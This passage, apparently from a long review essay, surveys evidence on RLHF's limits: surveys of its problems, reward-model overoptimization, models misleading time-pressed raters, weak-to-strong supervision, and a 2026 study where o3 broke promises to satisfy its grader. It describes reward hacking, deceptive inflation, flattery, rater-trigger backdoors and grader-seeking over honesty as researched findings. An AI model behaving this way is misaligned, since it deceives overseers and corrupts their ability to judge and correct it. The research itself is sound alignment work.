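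A commenter replied that the distinction may disappear as systems become more capable. Tasks vary, and a system that can work out what earns reward in each new one will outperform a system that has only learned fixed habits. The formula would then strengthen the habit of working out what earns reward. Turner is right that the mathematics doesn't show that systems want reward, but it doesn't rule that out either. Part of Cotra's argument also still holds, because she expected a system with other goals to seek control too.

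Turner also attacked the counting argument, which says that training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. He and others had noticed that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two numbers of up to four digits. The number of possible functions that give the right answers to those 992 and any answers to the rest has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add even though almost all of those functions are useless on new sums.

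Evan Hubinger answered that his own counting arguments were about the possible settings of a network's weights, which matter more to training than the number of functions. Turner replied that Hubinger had also agreed that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them this way. The addition example is a good reason to mostly discount the simple counting argument. It doesn't show that training will produce an honest network, because a network that schemes can also generalize perfectly well.

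The most important objection concerns systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, which Turner had set aside. A commenter asked about powerful systems trained for a very long time to achieve results in many environments, until they learned to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. A later reviewer pointed out that developers had already gone beyond applying some RLHF to a language model and were using reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning.

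Another commenter thought that critics who always appeal to different and more dangerous future algorithms have an unlimited excuse for ignoring present evidence, and noted that the core algorithms of reinforcement learning have changed little in thirty years. But developers can get a different system by applying the same algorithm for longer, to harder tasks, with rewards for results, and laboratories now do so. Turner's conclusion about light RLHF may well be correct, but it covers only a small part of how laboratories now train their best models. Even within that scope, one sympathetic commenter put the chance of scheming nearer 5% than 0.1%, which was not very reassuring.

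### Bentham's Bulldog and the word "RLHF"

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a claim that sounds much like the one critics attack. The blogger estimated that if people build AI systems capable of seizing power, there is about a 70% chance that the large majority would be aligned with humanity "because of RLHF", so this ability would pose no existential threat. The systems might still do lesser harm, such as behaving as badly as a human criminal or destabilising the world economy.

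One critic took "RLHF" literally, as distinct from training on AI feedback. The critic argued that Anthropic's Claude seemed better aligned than other models, and that this was probably due less to RLHF than to AI feedback guided by written principles. RLHF trains a model to satisfy people immediately, whereas real alignment requires it to act on principle. But writing down the right principles means settling hard questions in moral philosophy, so AI feedback would not be an easy solution either.

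A commenter objected that an AI system doesn't need to have solved ethics to be safe to use. If it is replacing a person, the commenter argued, it may only need to be more ethical and easier to correct than that person. The commenter also objected that the critic had faulted RLHF for failing to meet ordinary standards, but faulted AI feedback for failing to meet a far higher one. The critic partly agreed, but wanted a stricter standard for systems that might gain a great deal of power.

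The commenter also thought that Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods. The blogger had written of "roughly the methods we're currently using (RLHF)", and the commenter doubted that any leading laboratory still used RLHF in the old sense. The critic agreed that their essay had focused too narrowly on RLHF and promised to revise it. A third participant disagreed, saying that the blogger's statements about "RLHF" didn't consistently make sense when applied to other methods, and suspected that the blogger was confused about the difference between RLHF and those methods.

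On the broader reading, Bentham's Bulldog was not defending unaided raters, so evidence against them does little to weaken the claim. But the claim also becomes harder to test, because what counts as "present methods" changes whenever laboratories adopt something new. The critic's better objection to this version was that even a perfectly aligned Claude would not show that present methods are enough, as long as other companies' models, trained with similar methods, still had more obvious faults.

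Good behaviour from current models doesn't settle the dispute. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would reach after long reflection, he would probably pick Claude's, though he considers it a close call. He is still very worried about future models.

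## What the 2023 surveys of RLHF's problems showed

In 2023, several surveys collected the known problems with RLHF. They agreed that people without AI help cannot reliably supervise systems whose work is too hard for them to judge, as most of RLHF's developers had already said. But the surveys defined RLHF differently, so one treats a problem as a limit of the method where another treats it as something an extended version might fix.

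### Thirteen tractable problems and ten fundamental ones

The most thorough survey is by Casper and colleagues, who reviewed more than 250 papers in July 2023. They sorted the problems by the stage of training at which they arise, and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. Developers could reasonably deal with a tractable problem by doing RLHF better. Overcoming a fundamental one would take "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Counting the labelled items gives:

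| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Fitting the reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

Tractable problems can still be serious. A malicious rater could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, and so teach the model to misbehave in response to that phrase. People can also trick trained models into breaking their rules. Casper and colleagues call this second problem tractable because better training methods could help, though they admit that nobody had managed to guarantee a model's resistance to realistic attacks.

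The robot hand described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, is also an example of a tractable problem, because developers can show raters more of the scene. The corresponding fundamental problem is that people misjudge difficult work even with full information and plenty of time. The survey cites an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had no time limit.

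Another fundamental problem is that richer feedback takes more effort to give. Raters usually pick the better of two outputs, which doesn't show how much better it is. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of action, A and B. Raters always recognise that A is worth 1, but they recognise that B is worth 10 in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, they treat B as worth 0, so they prefer A.

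Raters see an average value of 0.4 × 10 = 4 in B, four times the value of A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the pairwise formula gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's. If the policy initially chooses each type half the time, training with β = 0.1 makes it choose A about 98% of the time. If B is actually always worth 10, the average value of the policy's actions falls from 5.5 to about 1.2.

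Making B worth 1,000 wouldn't change this, because B would still lose 60% of comparisons. Asking raters for scores would help in this case, since B's average score would be higher. But people find scores harder to give than comparisons, and different raters use the scale differently. Helping raters recognise B's value would also work. If they recognised it in 60% of cases, B would win most comparisons and the same training would favour B just as strongly.

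If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single reward model learns to favour short answers for everyone. In three of the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. The usual methods treat the disagreement as noise, although some of it may come from real differences in what people value.

Four more of the fundamental problems can arise even if raters make no mistakes. Many different reward models can fit the same comparisons. Suppose that in every pair the correct answer is also the more confident one. A reward model that rewards confidence will then fit the data as well as one that rewards correctness, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Any such error gives the policy something to exploit, and the survey cites evidence that more capable agents are more likely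 to exploit it.

The policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *AI Alignment*, an October 2023 survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin during testing, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

They add that a failure to generalize from training can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a faulty reward. A chatbot may give a harmful answer because it failed to carry over what it learned in training, or because raters rewarded similar answers that seemed helpful. Better raters would help with the second cause but not necessarily with the first.

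The last of the four is that optimal agents tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Casper and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model trained with RLHF would have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. They also give chatbots' flattery of users as an example. Flattery is weak evidence for anything like a takeover, since a model can flatter people because raters reward it. The theory also concerns optimal agents, and training may not produce one. Alex Turner, some of whose papers they cite on this point, later argued that reinforcement learning need not produce a system whose goal is reward.

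### How much depends on the definition

Suppose raters keep missing security flaws in a model's code. A company could give them more time, which would still be RLHF, or give them an AI critic that points out possible flaws. Under a narrow definition of RLHF, using the critic makes this a different method, so a flaw that people can find only with the critic's help is a fundamental problem for RLHF, while under a broad definition it is a tractable one. A problem could therefore stop counting as fundamental just because people started using "RLHF" more broadly.

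It isn't clear whether Casper and colleagues think AI-assisted feedback still counts as RLHF. They define RLHF by its three stages, and include AI-assisted feedback in a list of methods that can "replace or combine with" parts of it. AI-assisted feedback comes first among the methods for addressing problems with human feedback, and they mention debate and recursive reward modelling as related research.

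Their appendix suggests a narrower view. There they write that people can't be expected to evaluate superhuman models properly on complex tasks, and that solving this would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does". They also call the distinction between tractable and fundamental "soft", and describe three of the ten fundamental problems as marginal. A fourth, that one reward cannot represent a diverse society, they describe as a limitation of alignment itself and not of RLHF. (The appendix also says that the fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but a "not" is evidently missing, because the main text says the opposite.)

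The table lists all ten. The last column goes beyond the survey and considers whether AI help for the raters could reduce each problem.

| Fundamental problem | Qualification in the appendix | Could AI help for raters reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks badly | None | Yes, if the help is reliable |
| Models can mislead raters | None | Yes, unless the assistant misleads them too |
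| Good feedback costs more | None | Yes, by making careful judging cheaper |
| Richer feedback takes more effort | None | Yes, by doing some of the work |
| A reward cannot fully express one person's values | Marginal | Not much |
| One reward cannot represent a diverse society | A limitation of alignment itself | No |
| Reward models can generalise badly from correct labels | Marginal | Partly, by making varied examples cheaper |
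| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | None | Partly, by making the reward more accurate |
| Policies can fail in new situations despite correct rewards | Marginal | Not directly |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | None | Not directly |

If RLHF includes AI-assisted judgement, the first four problems might become tractable. The other six would mostly remain, but they would also affect debate and recursive reward modelling, which train a system on a learned reward too. Casper and colleagues say that many of the problems are not unique to RLHF. These six are therefore better reasons for adding other safeguards than for replacing RLHF with another way of training on an overseer's judgement.

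Casper and colleagues doubt that AI assistance would be enough. They cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. These figures alone don't show that the feedback was bad, because an assistant that catches people's mistakes will also disagree with them. Casper and colleagues' stronger objection is that somebody first has to make sure the assistant is aligned, so AI feedback cannot in theory be a comprehensive solution to alignment. Recursive reward modelling is an attempt to deal with this problem, though its proposers did not show that it would work.

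Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection with different weaknesses, including training against deliberately difficult inputs, independent testing, and research into how models work internally. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous outputs, only 0.1% get past all three when the safeguards fail independently, but 10% do when they all have the same blind spot. The researchers acknowledge that such independence may be hard to find.

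### Deployed systems and "capabilities capture"

Casper and colleagues say they are assessing RLHF as a way to align deployed systems. They mention chatbots that revealed private information, invented facts or flattered users after RLHF training. They write that research and product teams already knew about many such faults, but that few people had set them out systematically in public. They also want companies to tell the public or auditors how they chose their raters, handled disagreement, and tested the reward model and the finished system.

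The survey is mostly about the danger of relying on RLHF, whatever the developers of RLHF intended. Casper and colleagues warn that using RLHF without additional safety techniques "risks doubling-down on flawed approaches to AI alignment". This warning applies to any company that does this, even one that has never claimed RLHF is enough.

The survey also quotes Paul Christiano describing RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on "more challenging alignment problems". A footnote gives debate and recursive reward modelling as his examples of such problems, but in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano presents both as proposals for solving alignment. He calls them plausible approaches for mildly superhuman systems and says they "build directly on RLHF".

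Debate reuses parts of RLHF, so a company that adopts debate would still be using much of the older method. The footnote obscures this connection by mistakenly counting debate among the harder problems, as if researchers might finish with RLHF and then move on to debate.

When the survey's authors announced it online, they wrote that RLHF had not served as a stepping stone towards more robust techniques. It seemed to them to have undergone a sort of "capabilities capture", in which its effect on what AI systems could do had become more prominent than its effect on safety. They accepted that RLHF was meant to lead to better methods, but thought it was mainly improving products.

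The survey's wording was tentative, and it doesn't measure either effect. RLHF could also have improved products and helped safety research at the same time. To show that its commercial success displaced stronger methods, one would need to know how much work on them would have happened without that success. The charge also came only about five years after the proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling, which is a short time to develop finished methods.

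### Segerie's compendium

Six months before the survey, in January 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which lists twenty problems. Segerie was later one of the survey's many authors, and the group paid attention to the compendium when designing the survey, so the two lists are not independent assessments.

Segerie started with an extra "problem 0", that RLHF is confusing. He wrote that even junior alignment researchers like him had thought RLHF was "a not-too-bad-solution" to outer alignment. Most critics offer weaker evidence that anyone in the field held a view like the one they attack. But this is one person's recollection of a fairly mild view, and he wasn't describing any laboratory's plan.

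He distinguished "vanilla" from "broadly construed" RLHF, davidad's terms for what amount to the narrow and broad senses. He thought the vanilla version was insufficient for alignment, and meant the list to show which problems a broader version should solve.

Some of the problems concern reinforcement learning itself. Segerie repeats a story from Christiano in which OpenAI trained a model to produce text with positive sentiment. The model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and steered its text towards a wedding whatever the prompt. Segerie wasn't sure whether this was a serious problem, because the model had only become repetitive. He would worry more if he saw training strengthen a tendency that was bad in itself.

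Other problems concern the human feedback. Segerie estimated that the data for aligning ChatGPT cost about $1 million, which he didn't consider much for OpenAI, though future systems might need more expensive data and scarcer experts. He suggested that AI feedback guided by written principles might solve all of these problems, including the raters' systematic errors. That view is more optimistic than the one in the survey he later helped to write.

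Segerie also described a problem with using comparisons for very consequential actions. People can watch two backflips and choose the better one, but they can't let an AI system transform the world twice and then say which result they preferred. If the system needs to see bad outcomes to learn to avoid them, some of its training would be too dangerous to carry out. Developers could train it on harmless tasks first, but it would then have to apply what it learned in much more dangerous situations. They could instead have people judge plans before anyone carries them out, which would require those people to predict consequences they had never seen.

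Segerie said his last four problems were not specifically objections to RLHF, since no technique then applied to language models solved them. One was making a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. He was not very worried about this, because letting itself be switched off is a simple behaviour that people could recognise and reward. That may be true of a system like ChatGPT, but a more capable one might be deceptively aligned.

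Segerie said that he was still confused and would have preferred two or three underlying problems to a long list. The number twenty doesn't mean much, because some of the problems overlap, he expected others to disappear as models improved, and he called some low-priority.

### Where other surveys put RLHF

*Large Language Model Alignment*, a September 2023 survey, puts RLHF under "non-recursive oversight", which is for systems that people can supervise by themselves. It reserves scalable oversight for systems with superhuman abilities, so RLHF is not a scalable solution in this scheme. The survey adds that non-recursive methods could become components of scalable oversight.

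In *AI Alignment*, Ji and colleagues discuss ordinary RLHF in its own section, then broaden the name to "RLxF", where the x can stand for feedback from AI systems or from people and AI systems together. They call RLxF "a fundamental framework for scalable oversight". Someone could fairly cite them as proposing a form of RLHF as a scalable approach, but only in the broad sense, and the framework would still need methods that work.

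They also say such methods are necessary because raters are inconsistent, can be biased, and struggle with complex tasks, and because a single reward model may miss the variety of human values. They cite Casper and colleagues for part of this, so the two surveys share some of their case against ordinary RLHF. They also warn that a system could deliberately produce answers that people find hard to understand and judge, which would make the feedback uninformative.

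These surveys use different labels but are compatible on the facts. In all of them, a person choosing alone between two answers is doing ordinary RLHF. If an AI critic helps that person, Ji and colleagues would call the result RLxF, while Casper and colleagues might say it was no longer RLHF, but neither label indicates whether the critic is any good.

### What later work kept and changed

Later writers have kept the main diagnosis. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) says that methods such as RLHF are limited by their reliance on people's ability to judge outputs that may be superhuman. The paper focuses more on comparing remedies than on listing further problems. It presents a general test of how well different feedback schemes support alignment, and a small experiment that applies the test to debate and two alternatives.

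The remedies also remained less developed than RLHF. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats scalable oversight, in which an AI assistant supports human evaluation, as a separate category. It reports that developers had not yet used these techniques on large-scale systems and had tried only simpler schemes inspired by them. At the end of 2024, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* still lists basic questions as unsolved, such as whether one model could usefully critique every kind of task and how people and AI systems should work together to give feedback.

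Other researchers study RLHF as an ordinary engineering technique. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) cover language models but mostly discuss control and robotics, where many of the basic methods originated. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls RLHF a cornerstone of alignment after pretraining, and cites Casper and colleagues among its sources for the method's "well-documented limitations". These include rewards that barely distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, policies that exploit flaws in the reward model, and models that lose general abilities when training focuses too much on one reward.

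Work like this tries to reduce reward hacking while continuing to use RLHF. That is consistent with the 2023 survey's claim that better methods could alleviate even some fundamental problems, but it doesn't test the survey's claim that no form of RLHF can remove them entirely.

The meaning of "RLHF" has changed more since 2023 than the diagnosis of its problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, includes AI feedback, Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization in its chapter on RLHF. In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed direct preference optimization among methods that could complement or replace reinforcement learning. Their definition of RLHF requires a separate reward model, which direct preference optimization doesn't have. Critics who apply their list of problems to RLHF as the textbook defines it therefore need to check which of the ten still apply,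 especially the four that come from how people give feedback.

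## Experiments on whether RLHF works when raters cannot judge the output

Researchers can't directly test RLHF on work that nobody can judge, because they couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. Instead, they simulate the problem by using a large model as the rater, giving human raters too little time, or having a small model supervise a bigger one. These experiments mostly suggest that unaided human ratings would scale poorly, although the best-known study of models misleading their raters had serious faults. More recent work has found that models can learn to aim at whatever is grading them, which better raters would not prevent.

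### How far a reward model can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality changes as a policy trains harder against an imperfect reward model. Using people would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, then used them to supply the reward for training the policy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track its score, which they treated as the true reward, alongside the smaller model's prediction.

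The true reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × d. At e (about 2.7) times that distance, the whole gain has gone and the model is no better than before training.

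Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.7. If a larger reward model reduces b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, when d is 4.5, so developers can train further before the true reward starts to fall. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance.

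Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve, d × (a − b × d), to results from the simpler method of generating n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. They chose the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and true reward was about the same. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

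*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of true quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law for how the amount of preference data limits the result. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

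These results concern only the reward model's mistakes in predicting the judge. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so the experiments did not model a rater who believes a false answer. Gao and colleagues called this their main limitation.

Their remedies also depend on good judges. Developers can stop training when true quality peaks, but only if someone can see that it has started to fall. They can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues had not tested, retraining k times this way adds b × d × log k to the true reward. But on work that people can't judge, the new comparisons would contain the same mistakes as the old ones.

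### What training rewards when raters see only part of the work

Raters can go wrong simply because they don't see everything. Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues worked out what RLHF does in this case, and Emmons explains the theory to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Emmons's example is a child whose parents have told him to clean the house, though he would rather play. He might sweep the dirt under the couch, or he might really clean but keep walking through the living room with the broom so that his parents notice. Some invented numbers show why training could favour either behaviour:

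| Behaviour | True value | Value as the parents see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning efficiently, mostly out of sight | 10 | 8 |
| Sweeping dirt under the couch | 5 | 9 |
| Cleaning, with detours through the living room | 9 | 9 |

Efficient cleaning would be best for the parents, but it looks worst to them. Lang and colleagues call the couch strategy deceptive inflation, because it makes the parents overestimate the work more. They call the detours overjustification, because they correct the parents' underestimate but make the cleaning worse.

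Their main theorem is that if RLHF finds the policy that looks best to raters, and that policy is not actually the best, then the policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. On average, the value raters see equals the true value plus their overestimate minus their underestimate. So if a policy is worse than the best one but looks at least as good, raters must overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the best one.

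The theorem doesn't establish how large these errors will be. It also doesn't require the system to have a model of its raters' beliefs, since trial and error is enough to find behaviour that raters approve of. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the judge being human, so an AI grader that sees only part of the work would create the same incentives. Replacing people with AI therefore helps only if the AI sees or understands more than they do.

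Filan suggested that overjustification might sometimes be welcome, since an overseer who is worried about an AI system may gladly give something up to be kept informed. Deceptive inflation is the more serious failure for very capable systems, because the raters think things are going well.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

The best-known experimental evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two kinds of task and asked people to judge the results under time pressure.

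In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

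For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which imitated the tests people tended to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
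|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more accurate, if at all. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They were not making less effort, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

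On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

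Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward on the reading task was flawed in a way the original paper did not mention. During training, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which left the model unable to work out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

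Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy was barely better than guessing. Even with the cut passages, accuracy did not fall as the predicted reward rose, so the original result was fragile and also depended on the missing text.

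In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-examination, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, because the dispute is about raters who can't check an answer. But they should have disclosed this in the original paper, and the reply doesn't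 justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained.

The reading task offers limited evidence about more capable systems. The usual worry is that a system will know the right answer when its raters don't, but on this task neither could know it, so training had little to reinforce except persuasion. The programming result is better evidence of judges being misled, although the reward there came from two simple tests, not human ratings. Neither experiment shows how often RLHF would have this effect in a well-run laboratory.

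Chandna and colleagues accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and wrote that real products trained on user feedback had already done so. The most prominent example of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had begun flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

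Paid raters work from instructions, whereas users rate conversations about their own lives and may simply enjoy being praised. The GPT-4o episode is thus a clear failure of human judgement as a training signal, but it provides little evidence about the limits of what people can judge, because people easily recognised the flattery once the model was in wide use. A comparable fault in work that nobody understood could have stayed in the product much longer.

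### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Mistaken raters would do less harm if the system learned what they meant instead of copying their mistakes. In December 2023, members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had been announced five months earlier, tested whether this happens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticised the laboratories' plans earlier that year, was a co-author.

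The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes some mistakes.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

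If a small model is right 60% of the time, and a large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels but would reach 90% with correct labels, the large model has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of zero means the large model does no better than the small one.

There is reason to hope for more than zero, because a large model has already learned a great deal from text and the labels may only need to show it which parts of that knowledge are wanted. But a model with unlimited data that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

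On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the large model could recover over 40% of a small gap, but almost nothing when its supervisor was among the smallest models.

Results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The large model was trained on a smaller model's labels to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the smaller model's accuracy and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%. If the smaller model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 61.5%.

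The researchers improved the results on some tasks. One method encouraged the large model to stay confident in its own predictions even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method can only work if the large model's own predictions are right. Another method passed the labels up through models of intermediate size, much as developers might use one AI system to help align the next. This helped with chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling.

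When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose early in training, then fell as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the recovery by about five percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Encouragingly, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones on the language tasks.

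Burns and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". RLHF was OpenAI's main alignment method, and the conclusion agreed with what the company had said when it set up their team.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 RLHF paper, discussed the result in a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He described an extreme plan in which developers collect some human feedback, hope the model generalises from it, and do nothing more. He had always been sceptical of it but thought someone should run the experiment. He said the poor result on reward modelling was "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale".

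Leike added that people are different from small models, so this was reasoning by analogy and not a proof. He also said people were not yet weak supervisors, because they could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

Supervising a large model with human raters could be harder or easier than supervising it with a smaller model. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons it could be harder. Human mistakes may be easier for a large model to copy, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and learned how people think, while its training did little to teach it how a smaller model errs. The large models in the experiment had also been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made good performance unusually easy to bring out. Supervision by humans could be easier because they can do things that a small model supplying labels can't, such as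 looking up a fact or noticing that they don't know enough to judge an answer.

Burns and colleagues also did not train a policy on the reward model, so they measured how well the large model learned people's preferences, not how a system trained on those preferences would behave. Leike expected poor generalisation to lead directly to systems that perform well below their abilities. He also made what he called a bold claim, that getting a model to use its full abilities on a task would largely solve deception too, partly because an equally capable monitor could then catch bad behaviour. He accepted that a model might still behave well almost all the time while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

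*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returned to reward models trained on a weaker model's labels and tested them on preferences different from those in their training data. As its title indicates, improvement on familiar data does not guarantee improvement elsewhere. This is a particular concern for RLHF because its users would have to train models on work people can judge and hope that what the models learn carries over to work people can't.

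### Models that side with the grader

Some failures would remain even if every judgement were correct. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, neither training on outputs nor ordinary testing can distinguish a model that aims to do what developers want from one that aims to satisfy the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished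 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. On a set of 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, such as users against the company's leadership, and the models' tendency to take sides in those conflicts changed little. This suggests that the late version had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

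In another experiment, they used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results support part of Ajeya Cotra's prediction that models would learn to play the training game. They also weaken Alex Turner's argument that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce systems that seek reward, although Turner had claimed only that the mathematics doesn't imply that it must. They don't show that o3 had a hidden long-term goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their method can't distinguish the two.

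The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, but the effect did not appear. This is one researcher's course project on a different model, but it is a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

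Automated graders judged o3's answers during the training in question, so this is not a failure of narrow RLHF and does not show that human ratings are worse than other rewards. Debate, AI feedback and software tests could all produce a model that aims for its grader's approval. Human raters may make the consequences worse, because a model that aims for the approval of a fallible grader also learns to give answers that the grader wrongly rewards.

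### Why such traits spread

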